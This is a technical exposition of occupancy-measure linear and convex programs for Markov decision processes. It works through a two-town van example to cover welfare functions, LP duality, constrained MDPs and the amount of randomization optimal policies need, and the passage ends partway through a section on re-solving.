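# Occupancy-measure convex programs for constrained and welfare-maximizing policies in Markov decision processes

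## Markov decision processes, stakeholders and welfare functions

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions with uncertain outcomes. At each step, an agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of moving to each state depends only on the current state and action. The model came out of operations research in the 1950s. Economists, ecologists and engineers use it, and it is the standard framework for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards.

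A standard Markov decision process (MDP) has a single reward, but many decisions affect several stakeholders who want different things, such as the drivers on a taxi platform or the districts along a bus network. Choosing for all of them requires a way to compute good policies and a rule for comparing what each stakeholder gets. Welfare functions from economics provide the rule. Computing the policies is difficult because the problem is not convex (defined below) when the unknowns are the action probabilities. It becomes convex when they are occupancy measures, the shares of time the agent spends on each action in each state.

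### The model and the value vector

A finite MDP has finite sets of states and actions, a transition probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a starting state. A policy gives the probability of each action, based on the current state and possibly the past. It is stationary if it depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it never randomizes. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, note that when there is one reward to maximize, a policy that uses the whole past can do no better than the best stationary one.

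Rewards arrive forever, so their plain sum may be infinite. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t. With n stakeholders, each has a reward function r_i, as in the multi-objective MDPs of *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025), and stakeholder i's value under a policy is

V_i = (1 − γ) · E( r_i(s_0, a_0) + γ r_i(s_1, a_1) + γ² r_i(s_2, a_2) + … )

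where E is the expectation over everything random. The factor 1 − γ only sets the scale: a stakeholder who earns 1 at every step has value 1. The list (V_1, …, V_n) is the value vector of the policy.

### The two-town example

A van serves two towns, North and South, and starts in North. Each day it either stays where it is or moves to the other town, and moves always succeed. Stakeholder N earns 1 for each day the van stays in North, stakeholder S earns 1 for each day it stays in South, and neither earns anything on a day the van moves. The discount factor is 1/2, so the first day has half of the total weight, the second a quarter, and the third an eighth.

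The four stationary deterministic policies produce three value vectors (V_N, V_S). If the van stays whenever it is in North, it never reaches South, and the values are (1, 0) whatever the policy prescribes in South. If it moves out of North and then stays in South, neither town gains anything on the first day and S gets the remaining weight, so the values are (0, 1/2). If it moves every day, the values are (0, 0). S can never get more than 1/2, because the van needs a day to reach South.

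None of these policies gives something to both stakeholders. A van with a calendar could manage it by staying one day, moving on the second and serving South from then on, for values of (1/2, 1/4). A stationary policy has no calendar, so it has to randomize. Let p be the probability of staying when the van is in North and q the probability of staying when it is in South. A stakeholder's value from any town is half of today's expected reward plus half of the value from wherever the van is tomorrow. Solving those equations for a start in North gives

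V_N = p(2 − q) / (3 − p − q)  and  V_S = q(1 − p) / (3 − p − q).

Setting p = 1 returns (1, 0), and setting p = 0 and q = 1 returns (0, 1/2), as it should.

### Convex programs and checkable answers

A linear program maximizes a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. A convex program is more general, requiring only a convex feasible set and, for maximization, a concave objective. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, defines a convex set as one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. The value of a concave objective at the midpoint between two candidates is at least the average of its values at the two.

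Convexity matters because every local optimum of a convex program is also a global one. eCampusOntario's *Local and Global Optima in Convex Optimization* proves this by contradiction. Suppose no nearby feasible point is better than x, but some distant feasible point y is. The whole segment from x to y is feasible. Along it, concavity keeps the objective at or above the straight line that rises from the value at x to the value at y, so points on the segment right next to x are better than x, which contradicts the assumption. An algorithm that keeps making small improvements therefore cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally optimal.

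Another benefit is that the solution can come with a proof that it is optimal. Every linear program has a dual program, and each feasible solution of the dual gives an upper bound on the value of the original. The best such bound equals the optimal value, so a solver can return solutions to both programs, and anyone can check optimality with arithmetic, without trusting the solver. Convex programs that meet mild conditions have duals that work the same way. In the two-town example, the bound can be found by hand. The total reward on any day is at most 1, so V_N + V_S cannot exceed 1. Staying in North reaches 1, so no policy has a higher total.

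This is why some people who want AI systems with checkable guarantees care about such problems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches with three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification; and a verifier, which supplies a proof or comparable assurance that the system meets the specification relative to the model. An MDP small enough to write out can serve as the world model, limits on stakeholders' values can serve as the specification, and a solver's ceiling is the sort of evidence a verifier can check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists both balancing competing preferences and methods for building systems guaranteed to meet their specifications among its research areas. The weak point is the model, since a proof that assumes a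 van's moves always succeed gives little assurance on an icy road. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn formally analysable models and keep correcting them, which is more a research programme than a finished method.

### Averaging two policies does not average their values

None of these benefits is available if the unknowns are the action probabilities. For example, the van's policies "always stay" (p = 1, q = 1) and "go South and stay there" (p = 0, q = 1) have values (1, 0) and (0, 1/2), which average to (1/2, 1/4). But averaging their action probabilities gives the policy with p = 1/2 and q = 1, whose values are (1/3, 1/3) by the formulas above.

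The mismatch arises because the averaged policy tosses its coin again every morning. A van that leaves North for good at the first tails has a 1/4 chance of still being there after two tosses and a 1/8 chance after three. Tossing once, on the first morning, and keeping the result would give exactly (1/2, 1/4). So would a stationary policy with p = 2/3, but nothing in the two original policies suggests that value. The total V_N + V_S is 2/3 at the midpoint, below the 3/4 average of the two endpoints, so it is not a concave function of the action probabilities.

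Optimizing directly over action probabilities is not a convex problem in general. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, give a small MDP in which the value of a single reward is not concave in the action probabilities. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) has an example with a constraint, where the objective is not concave and the set of policies that satisfy the constraint is not convex.

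Local search can then get stuck at a suboptimal policy. Suppose, for this paragraph only, that a day of service in South pays 3 instead of 1 and that the operator wants the largest total. Going South at once is best, with a total of 3/2. The policy "stay in North, and drive back if ever in South" has a total of 1. If the van instead leaves North with a small probability ε and stays in South with a small probability δ, the total becomes 1 − ε(3 − 4δ)/(2 + ε − δ), which is below 1 for every positive ε so long as δ is under 3/4. A trip South takes two moving days, and a van that nearly always turns straight round rarely serves South long enough to make up for them. Changing δ alone leaves the total at 1, because the van never reaches South. An operator who starts from this policy and accepts only small changes that raise the total therefore stays at 1.

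How much this non-convexity matters in practice is debatable. Agarwal and colleagues proved that when the starting distribution gives enough weight to the states an optimal policy visits, any policy that no small change can improve is close to globally optimal. They conclude that non-convexity is not the fundamental challenge for typical gradient methods and attribute more of the difficulty to poor exploration. The van example above fits their account. If half of the training runs began in South, staying there would earn a reward immediately, and the bad policy would no longer be a stationary point. However, their theorem applies to a single reward and does not cover limits on several stakeholders' values or a nonlinear welfare function.

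### Welfare functions

A welfare function maps each value vector to a number, or at least ranks the vectors. V_(1) denotes the lowest value in a vector, V_(2) the second lowest, and so on.

Utilitarian welfare is the sum V_1 + … + V_n. It is easy to handle when an AI agent acts for several principals with the same discount factor, because their rewards add up to a single reward and the problem becomes an ordinary MDP (*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, 2026).

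Max-min welfare is the lowest value, V_(1), so it cannot distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 0). Leximin compares the lowest values first, then the second lowest if those are equal, and so on. It ranks (1, 0) above (0, 1/2), and (0, 1/2) above (0, 0). Leximin is a ranking rather than a formula, but formulas can approximate it. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) gives a sum that multiplies the i-th lowest value by α^i. With α = 0.1, that sum is higher for (0, 1) than for (0.05, 0.05), whereas leximin ranks (0.05, 0.05) higher.

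Generalized Gini welfare is w_1 V_(1) + … + w_n V_(n), where the weights are non-negative and never increase from the worst off to the best off. Equal weights give the utilitarian ranking, and putting all the weight on the worst off gives max-min.

Nash welfare is the product (V_1 − d_1) × … × (V_n − d_n), where the disagreement point d lists what each stakeholder would get if no agreement were reached. Maximizing the sum of the logarithms of these gains gives the same policy.

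Here is how these functions score five policies for the van, with Gini weights of 3/4 and 1/4 and a disagreement point of (0, 0):

| Policy | (V_N, V_S) | Utilitarian | Max-min | Gini | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay in North | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Go South and stay | (0, 1/2) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Move every day | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave North with probability 1/2 each day, then stay in South | (1/3, 1/3) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
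| Leave North with probability 1/3 each day, then stay in South | (1/2, 1/4) | 3/4 | 1/4 | 5/16 | 1/8 |

Of the five, utilitarian welfare favours the first policy, max-min and this Gini function favour the fourth, and Nash welfare favours the last.

All of these welfare functions suit convex optimization, though Nash welfare must first be rewritten as a sum of logarithms, which is concave, because the Nash product is not. The utilitarian sum is linear. Generalized Gini welfare is the smallest weighted sum over all ways of assigning the weights to the stakeholders, and the minimum of several linear functions is concave. Max-min welfare is a special case of generalized Gini welfare. The difficulty in the van example therefore comes entirely from the step from action probabilities to values.

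Concavity has an ethical reading as well. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, require it of any fairness measure alongside three other properties: raising someone's value never lowers the score, swapping names changes nothing, and a vector in which everyone gets c scores c. Concavity, on their account, expresses a preference for equality through diminishing marginal gains. (Nash welfare meets the last requirement only in rescaled form, as the geometric mean of the values.)

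The first of those three properties rules out minimizing inequality directly. The van that moves every day treats both towns equally, but neither gets anything. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a similar example with costs in *Welfarist Control Design*. Minimizing the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, selects costs of (3, 3) over (1, 2), although (3, 3) is worse for both people. Despite its name, generalized Gini welfare avoids this problem because it rewards higher values as well as equal ones.

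Fairness and the total do not always conflict. Tu and Delage's group proved that when the participants are interchangeable, a policy that maximizes the total and treats them all alike is optimal for every welfare function with the four properties. In the van example, if a fair coin picks the starting town, staying put yields (1/2, 1/2), which is the largest possible total, split evenly. The actual example starts in North, and that asymmetry alone makes the welfare functions favor different policies.

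The welfare function here always applies to the value vector, and so to expected totals. Under the single coin toss on the first morning, the lowest expected value is 1/4, even though one of the towns is certain to end up with nothing. Whether welfare should be computed from expected or realized totals is a separate dispute.

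## Choosing a policy by linear programming (from the 1960s)

The idea of replacing action probabilities with frequencies came from inventory control. Manne's *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models* (1959) considered a decision maker who faces the same kind of choice indefinitely. It formulated the problem as a linear program whose unknowns, x_ij, are the joint probabilities that the system is in state i and the decision is j. The published version, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions* (1960), used a stock-ordering example and connected two previously separate fields, linear programming and dynamic programming, which is Richard Bellman's method of valuing each state by what can still be earned from it.

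Manne maximized the long-run average reward. Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, reports that F. d'Epenoux treated discounted rewards in 1960 and that G. de Ghellinck published another average-reward program the same year. D'Epenoux (1963) later gave an English account of the discounted case in *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory Problem*. The discounted version is simpler and is the one that fits the van.

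### Occupancy measures and flow constraints

The occupancy measure of a policy is the set of numbers

x(s,a) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · Pr(s_t = s and a_t = a), with t = 0, 1, 2, …

Each x(s,a) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends taking action a in state s. Some papers, such as *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023), leave out the factor 1 − γ, so the values add up to 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1.

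These numbers cannot be chosen freely, because a van can only spend time in South if it has driven there. Let μ(s) be the probability of starting in state s. At time 0 the probability of being in s′ is μ(s′). At any later time t it is the sum, over all states s and actions a, of the probability of having taken a in s at time t − 1, multiplied by P(s′ | s, a). Multiplying each of these equations by (1 − γ)γ^t and adding them over all t gives the flow constraints, one for each state s′:

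Σ_a x(s′,a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) x(s,a)

The left side is the time spent in s′, and the right side is the time that flows into it, from the start or from other states. Adding the constraints over all states gives Σ x = (1 − γ) + γ Σ x, so Σ x is automatically 1.

The derivation assumed only that the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The policy need not be stationary, so the flow constraints also hold for policies that depend on the time or the history, or that randomize only once. Every policy therefore gives a point in the occupancy polytope, the set of all non-negative x that satisfy the flow constraints.

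### Every point of the polytope is a policy

For the linear program to be useful, the converse has to hold too: the polytope must not contain frequencies that no policy can produce. Take any x in it, let ρ(s) = Σ_a x(s,a) be the time spent in s, and define a stationary policy by

π(a | s) = x(s,a) / ρ(s) wherever ρ(s) > 0.

In states where ρ(s) = 0, the policy can use any action probabilities. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) gives every action equal probability there.

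Now x(s,a) = ρ(s) π(a | s) in every state, since both sides are zero where ρ(s) is zero. Substituting this into the flow constraints gives a system with one equation and one unknown ρ(s) per state:

ρ(s′) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ_s ρ(s) P_π(s′ | s)

where P_π(s′ | s) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under π. The actual time that π spends in each state solves this system, because every policy satisfies the flow constraints. No other solution exists. The difference d between two solutions would satisfy d(s′) = γ Σ_s d(s) P_π(s′ | s), and since the probabilities out of each state add up to 1, the sum of the absolute values of d would be at most γ times itself. That is possible only if d is zero everywhere. So ρ is the time π really spends in each state, and x is the occupancy measure of π. In a state with ρ(s) = 0 the policy's choice has no effect, because the policy never gets there.

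Together, the two directions show that every policy has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy. Derman (1962) had proved a similar result for several control problems, showing that the optimal rules belong to a subclass of all possible rules and that linear programs can find them.

The van with a calendar from the previous section, which stays in North for one day, moves on the second and then serves South, has x(North, stay) = 1/2, x(North, move) = 1/4 and x(South, stay) = 1/4. Dividing 1/2 by the total for North, 3/4, gives p = 2/3. This is the stationary policy that averaging the action probabilities of "always stay" and "go South and stay" failed to find. Averaging their occupancy measures finds it at once:

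| Policy | x(North, stay) | x(North, move) | x(South, stay) | x(South, move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go South and stay | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average of the two rows above | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Move every day | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

### Values are linear, and the van's options form a triangle

Grouping the sum that defines stakeholder i's value by state and action instead of by day gives

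V_i = Σ_{s,a} r_i(s,a) x(s,a).

The rewards are constants, so each V_i is a linear function of x. The same x determines every stakeholder's value, so the set of attainable value vectors is a linear image of the polytope and is therefore convex. Maximizing any one V_i, or a weighted sum of them, over the polytope is a linear program.

For the van, V_N is simply x(North, stay) and V_S is x(South, stay). With γ = 1/2 and a start in North, the flow constraints are

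V_N + x(North, move) = 1/2 + 1/2 · (V_N + x(South, move))

V_S + x(South, move) = 1/2 · (V_S + x(North, move))

The second equation gives x(North, move) = V_S + 2x(South, move). Putting that into the first leaves

V_N + 2V_S = 1 − 3x(South, move).

Since x(South, move) cannot be negative, V_N + 2V_S is at most 1. Conversely, any non-negative pair (V_N, V_S) with V_N + 2V_S ≤ 1 gives non-negative values for both moving variables, so some policy attains it. The attainable set is the triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1/2) and (0, 0).

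On the triangle's slanted edge the van never drives back to North, and S gains one unit of value for every two that N loses. All the policies in the earlier welfare table lie on this edge except the policy of moving the van every day, which is at the corner (0, 0). Choosing between the towns now means choosing a point in this triangle, a shape that was hard to see from the formulas in p and q.

Local search over x does not get stuck at "stay in North, and drive back if ever in South", as local search over action probabilities did when a day of service in South was worth 3. In the triangle, the total V_N + 3V_S rises steadily along the slanted edge from 1 at (1, 0) to 3/2 at (0, 1/2). A first step that puts a small weight t on the corner (0, 1/2) gives x = (1 − t, t/2, t/2, 0), in the order of the table's columns. The recovered policy leaves North with the small probability t/(2 − t) and always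 stays in South. This tiny step in x can completely change the action in South because the van had spent no time there, whereas small changes to the action probabilities could not do so.

### Why the corners are deterministic policies

A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a vertex. A vertex is a point that is not the midpoint of any two other points of the set. The vertices of the occupancy polytope are exactly the occupancy measures of deterministic policies.

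The proof counts the positive entries of a vertex. The columns of the flow constraints for these entries must be linearly independent, a standard fact about linear programs that Kallenberg (1983) includes in the preliminaries of *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems*. If the policy visits k states, these columns have non-zero entries only in the k rows for those states, since nothing flows into the others, so there are at most k columns. Each visited state needs at least one positive x(s,a), because otherwise the time spent there would be zero. So each has exactly one, and the policy never randomizes.

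Conversely, suppose the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy were the midpoint of two others. Entries cannot be negative, so both of these would be zero wherever the midpoint is zero. In each state, they could then be positive only for the action the policy chooses, and by the uniqueness argument above all three would be the same point.

An optimal deterministic policy therefore exists for any single reward. *On the Optimality of Pure Strategies*, a note in the same journal issue as Manne's 1960 paper, proved this for Manne's model, mainly from properties of linear programs. Several deterministic policies can share a vertex. The van has four deterministic policies but the triangle has three corners, because a van that always stays in North gets the same x whatever it would do in South. Karwowski and colleagues describe the polytope as the convex hull of the deterministic policies'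 points, which lie in a space of dimension |S|(|A| − 1), where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions in each. For the van that dimension is 2, although x has four entries.

A nonlinear welfare function can have its maximum in the middle of an edge, as max-min does at (1/3, 1/3). The policy then has to randomize or choose actions based on the time step.

### The dual program and Bellman's equation

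The same flow constraints yield a proof of how good the best policy can be. Take any numbers v(s), one for each state, multiply the constraint for s by v(s), and add the results. After rearranging, every x in the polytope satisfies

(1 − γ) Σ_s μ(s) v(s) = Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) · [ v(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

Now suppose the numbers v were chosen so that, for every state and action,

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

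Then each bracket is at least r(s,a), and since x is non-negative, the right side is at least Σ r(s,a) x(s,a), the value of the policy. So (1 − γ) Σ μ(s) v(s) is an upper bound on the value of every policy. The dual program minimizes this bound over all v that satisfy the inequalities.

Its solution is familiar from dynamic programming. Bellman's equation defines the optimal value of a state as

v*(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) v*(s′) ].

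The dual inequalities are the Bellman optimality equation with "at least" in place of "equals". Kallenberg (1983) calls a vector v that satisfies them superharmonic, and builds his linear programs on the fact that the optimal value v* is the smallest superharmonic vector. If we replace each entry v(s) of a superharmonic vector v by the largest right-hand side for that state, no entry increases and the new vector is still superharmonic. Repeating this step converges to v*, so v is at least v* in every state. A policy that takes a maximizing action for v* in every state attains v*, so the best value equals the lowest upper bound.

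If some states have no starting weight, the dual may leave their values undetermined. When both towns pay 1 and the van starts in North, v(North) = 2 and any v(South) from 2 to 4 solves the dual, although the optimal value in South is 2. Giving every state a positive starting weight removes the ambiguity.

### Proving how far a policy is from the best

Subtracting a policy's value from the upper bound gives the gap between them exactly:

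bound − value = Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) · [ v(s) − r(s,a) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

Each bracket is the slack in one dual inequality, and the policy loses value in proportion to that slack and to the time it spends on the corresponding action. A policy is optimal if it spends time only on actions with no slack.

In the earlier version, where the reward for staying in South is 3, the values v(North) = 3 and v(South) = 6 satisfy all four inequalities: staying in North requires 3 ≥ 1 + 3/2, moving from North requires 3 ≥ 0 + 6/2, staying in South requires 6 ≥ 3 + 6/2, and moving from South requires 6 ≥ 0 + 3/2. The upper bound is half of v(North), which is 3/2. "Go South and stay" has a total of 3/2, so it is optimal. "Stay in North" has a total of 1, and the slack on its only action is 1/2, so it falls short of the optimum by 1/2.

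Any values v(s) that satisfy the inequalities give a valid upper bound, even if they are not optimal. For example, setting v = 6 in both towns gives an upper bound of 3, which is valid but loose. If a guess violates some inequalities by at most ε, adding ε/(1 − γ) to every v(s) makes them all hold and raises the upper bound by only ε. An approximate solution from a solver with rounding errors, or from some other method, therefore still yields a rigorous bound, as long as someone can check every inequality. Models too large to write out need other methods because this check is infeasible.

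### Finite horizons and average rewards

If the process stops after T steps, the natural unknowns carry a date: x_t(s,a) is the probability of being in s and taking a at time t. The flow constraints become

Σ_a x_0(s,a) = μ(s) and Σ_a x_{t+1}(s′,a) = Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) x_t(s,a)

and the value is the sum of r(s,a) x_t(s,a) over states, actions and dates. Dividing x_t(s,a) by its sum over actions recovers a policy as before, and the proof is a simple induction from one date to the next. The policy may now depend on the date. The dual has a v_t(s) for each date with v_T = 0, and solving it from the last step backwards is ordinary backward induction.

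Even in the van example, a policy may need to depend on the date. Over three days without discounting, the attainable numbers of service days form a triangle with corners (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). To reach the midpoint of the slanted edge, (3/2, 1), a policy must move the van out of North on the first day with probability 1/2 and never move it after that. A policy with the same probabilities every day cannot do this, because if it might move the van on the first day, it might also do so on the second. Leaving on the second day gives each town one day of service, and (1, 1) is below the edge.

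The average-reward form drops the discount and the starting state. Here x(s,a) is the long-run share of time, and the constraints are

Σ_a x(s′,a) = Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) x(s,a) and Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) = 1.

This is Manne's case, and it works like the discounted program if every deterministic policy keeps returning to every state. Without that condition, the recovery formula can fail. In the van example, the constraints reduce to x(North, move) = x(South, move), so V_N + V_S can be as high as 1, and the point x(North, stay) = x(South, stay) = 1/2 is feasible. Dividing by the sums gives p = 1 and q = 1, so the van never moves. If it starts in North, it gives everything to N and nothing to S, instead of half to each.

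Under discounting, the policy on the slanted edge that treats both towns equally leaves North each day with probability 1 − γ. As γ approaches 1, this probability goes to zero, so in the limit the van never leaves. If the van instead leaves either town with probability 1/100 each day, both stakeholders get a long-run average of 0.495. Smaller probabilities bring the averages closer to 1/2, but no stationary policy gives both stakeholders exactly 1/2. A policy that can depend on the date does so by tossing a coin on the first day to decide whether to move, and never moving again.

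Another problem is that the solution doesn't specify actions in states where the process spends no long-run time. Kallenberg gives a model with three states in a row, in which staying in state 3 earns a reward of 4 per step, the highest in the model. The program's solution puts all its weight on that action and specifies none for states 1 and 2. An arbitrary choice there can trap the process in state 1 with a reward of 2 per step, or in state 2 with a reward of 3. The remedy in this case is to work backwards, choosing for each unspecified state an action that leads towards the states already settled. Discounting avoids the problem because a process that starts in state 1 spends discounted time in states 1 and 2 on the way to state 3, so the solution specifies actions there too.

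If the model has parts that cannot reach one another, even the optimal value can be wrong. Suppose a flood closes the road between the towns. The average-reward constraints still allow x(South, stay) = 1, although the van is in North. Eric Denardo and Bennett Fox repaired this in 1968 with a second set of variables y(s,a), which record how the process gets from its starting state to the states where it settles:

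Σ_a x(s′,a) + Σ_a y(s′,a) = β(s′) + Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) y(s,a)

where β(s′) is the positive weight on starting in s′. With the road closed, this forces the time spent in each town to equal its starting weight. The program has twice as many variables and equations. Arie Hordijk and Kallenberg showed in 1979 how to read off an optimal policy: use an action with positive x where the process spends long-run time, and an action with positive y elsewhere.

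However, a vertex of the larger program need not correspond to a deterministic policy. In one of Kallenberg's examples, it corresponds to a policy that randomizes. The simpler program is guaranteed to be enough for models in which every deterministic policy has a single set of states that it keeps revisiting, but John Tsitsiklis proved in 2007 that checking this property is NP-complete, so no efficient general test is known.

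### Size and solving time

The discounted program has one variable for each state and action and one equation for each state, and all variables must be nonnegative. A model with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10^1000 deterministic policies, but its program has only 10,000 variables and 1,000 equations. The dual has 1,000 unknowns and 10,000 inequalities. Adding stakeholders does not add variables, and a limit on one stakeholder's value adds one constraint.

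Any linear program can be solved in time polynomial in the number of bits needed to write it down. Researchers have also sought a strongly polynomial method, whose number of arithmetic operations depends only on the numbers of states and actions, not on how many digits the rewards and probabilities have. The main candidates are two old algorithms that move from one deterministic policy to another. Ronald Howard's policy iteration (1960) computes the value of the current policy and then switches every state to the action that looks best given those values. The simplex method with George Dantzig's rule switches only the state with the largest gain, then recomputes.

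Both rules improve on the policy where local search got stuck. When South pays 3, the policy "stay in North, and drive back if ever in South" has value 2 in North and 1 in South. Staying in South for a day and then continuing as before would be worth 3 + 1/2, a gain of 5/2, while moving from North would lose 3/2. So the first switch is in South, even though it doesn't change the value of starting in North. South is then worth 6, so moving there from North is worth 3, compared with 2 for staying. The second switch is therefore in North, and it gives the optimal policy.

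Yinyu Ye proved in *The Simplex and Policy-Iteration Methods Are Strongly Polynomial* (2011) that both methods are strongly polynomial when the discount factor is fixed. The bounds grow as the discount factor approaches 1, so they do not show that the methods are strongly polynomial when the discount factor is part of the input. For models whose moves always succeed, like the van's, *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes* (Post and Ye, 2012) proves that the simplex method with Dantzig's rule needs on the order of n³m² log² n iterations for n states and m actions, whatever the discount factor.

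Policy iteration has no such guarantee. In *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Zhong and Ye (2026) built models with at most two actions per state on which it takes exponentially many iterations in the number of states. The rewards make the successive policies run through the binary numbers in order, like a counter. The discount factor gets exponentially close to 1 as the model grows, so these examples do not contradict the 2011 result. They are also worst cases built for the purpose, which makes them weak evidence about ordinary problems. The number of iterations can grow faster than any polynomial even when the rewards are whole numbers no larger than 88, so large numbers are not the only cause.

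A linear-programming solver is optional, then, when there is one reward and no side conditions. Kallenberg argued for using one in 1983 because companies already had the software, the solution shows how the best policy responds when the data change, and the program accepts additional constraints. He knew of no other technique that could handle such constraints.

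## Adding stakeholder constraints (from the 1960s)

Suppose the van's operator wants to serve North as much as possible but has promised South a value of at least 1/4. This is a constrained MDP: the operator maximizes one expected total while keeping others above or below stated limits. Each stakeholder's value is a linear function of the occupancy measure, so the demand "stakeholder i gets at least b_i" is one more linear inequality:

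Σ_{s,a} r_i(s,a) x(s,a) ≥ b_i

Each demand adds one constraint to the program, and the variables and flow constraints stay the same. An upper limit, such as a fuel budget, reverses the inequality. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020) write the finite-horizon version this way in *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints*, and the policy follows from the solution by the same division as before.

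In the van example, the promise shrinks the triangle of attainable values to one with corners (1/2, 1/4), (0, 1/2) and (0, 1/4). North does best at (1/2, 1/4). The stationary policy that reaches this point is the one from the previous section that stays in North with probability 2/3 each day and never leaves South. With a promise of b, North's best value is 1 − 2b. The 2 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, interpreted as a welfare weight in the next section.

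Cyrus Derman and his co-authors began the theory. He and Morton Klein treated the finite-horizon case in 1965, and constrained problems are a main topic of his 1970 book, *Finite State Markovian Decision Processes*. For average rewards, early methods covered only models in which every deterministic policy settles into a single set of states. Derman and Arthur Veinott removed that restriction in 1972. In 1984 Hordijk and Kallenberg gave an algorithm for the general average-reward case, in which the best policy may have to change over time. The van needs such a policy if each town demands a long-run average of 1/2. Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) became the standard reference, and work on learning, such as *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020), usually starts from it.

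### Which demands are linear

Other demands can also be written as linear constraints on x. Requiring that South get at least half of what North gets means V_S − V_N/2 ≥ 0. Requiring that the van spend at most a tenth of its time driving limits the sum of two entries of x. Capping the probability of action a in state s at c means x(s,a) ≤ c · Σ_{a′} x(s,a′).

A limit on the probability of a bad total does not fit. Three policies for the van all have the same occupancy measure and the values (1/2, 1/4):

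| Policy | Chance that South gets nothing | Chance that South's total is below 1/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay one day, move on the second, then serve South | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in North with probability 2/3 each day, then serve South | 0 | 8/27 |
| Toss a coin once: stay in North for good, or go South for good | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Since x is the same in every row, no condition on x, linear or nonlinear, can separate the rows. The same goes for a limit on the variance of South's total.

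The usual remedy is to put the missing information into the state. Suppose South must get a day of service within the first five days with probability at least 0.9. If the state records the town, the date and whether the van has served South yet, this probability is a sum of entries of x, and the requirement is linear in x again. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Low and colleagues, 2024) does this for any requirement that a temporal logic formula can express, such as "reach the goal and never enter the danger zone". An automaton reads the states as they occur and tracks progress towards the requirement. The planner pairs each state with the automaton's current state and adds a reward of 1 for ending in an accepting state. The expected value of that reward is the probability of meeting the requirement.

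The automaton multiplies the number of states by its own size, and with two agents the program also has to cover every combination of their states and actions. Kalagarla and Low's group made the problem an order of magnitude smaller by letting each agent plan separately, on the assumption that the other meets its own requirement with high probability. Their method guarantees that the requirements are met, but it guarantees only a lower bound on the reward. For limits on a discounted total, the state has to include the running total, and the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the horizon.

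### How much randomization is necessary

Without constraints, some optimal policy is deterministic, because every vertex of the occupancy polytope belongs to a deterministic policy. A demand can create new vertices partway along the original edges, such as the one at (1/2, 1/4).

The counting argument from the previous section limits the number of states in which the policy must randomize. If the policy visits k states and m constraints are binding, meaning that they hold with equality, then k + m equations matter instead of k, so at most k + m entries of x are positive at a vertex. Each visited state needs at least one positive entry, which leaves at most m extra actions, so the policy randomizes in at most m states. The van has one binding constraint and randomizes only in North. A model with 1,000 states and three constraints has an optimal policy that randomizes in at most three states.

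Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, proved the same bound for models with infinitely many states and continuous ranges of actions. Dropping the discount factor causes more trouble. Dufour and Genadot (2019), in *A convex programming approach for discrete-time Markov decision processes*, point out that the time spent in a state can then be infinite, and that some solutions of the flow equations correspond to no policy at all. They use different unknowns and prove that stationary randomized policies still do as well as any others, under some continuity assumptions and provided that some policy exceeds every demand with room to spare. (This is Slater's condition. In the van example a promise of 1/2 to South would violate it, since South can get 1/2 but never more.)

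### Re-solving the problem each morning

An MDP without constraints has a single policy that is optimal from every starting state, but with constraints the best policy depends on where the process starts. If the van starts in South and South's promise is still 1/4, the best policy is to stay in South with probability 2/5 each day and, after moving to North, to remain there, which gives values (3/8, 1/4). This policy differs in both towns from the best one for a start in North.

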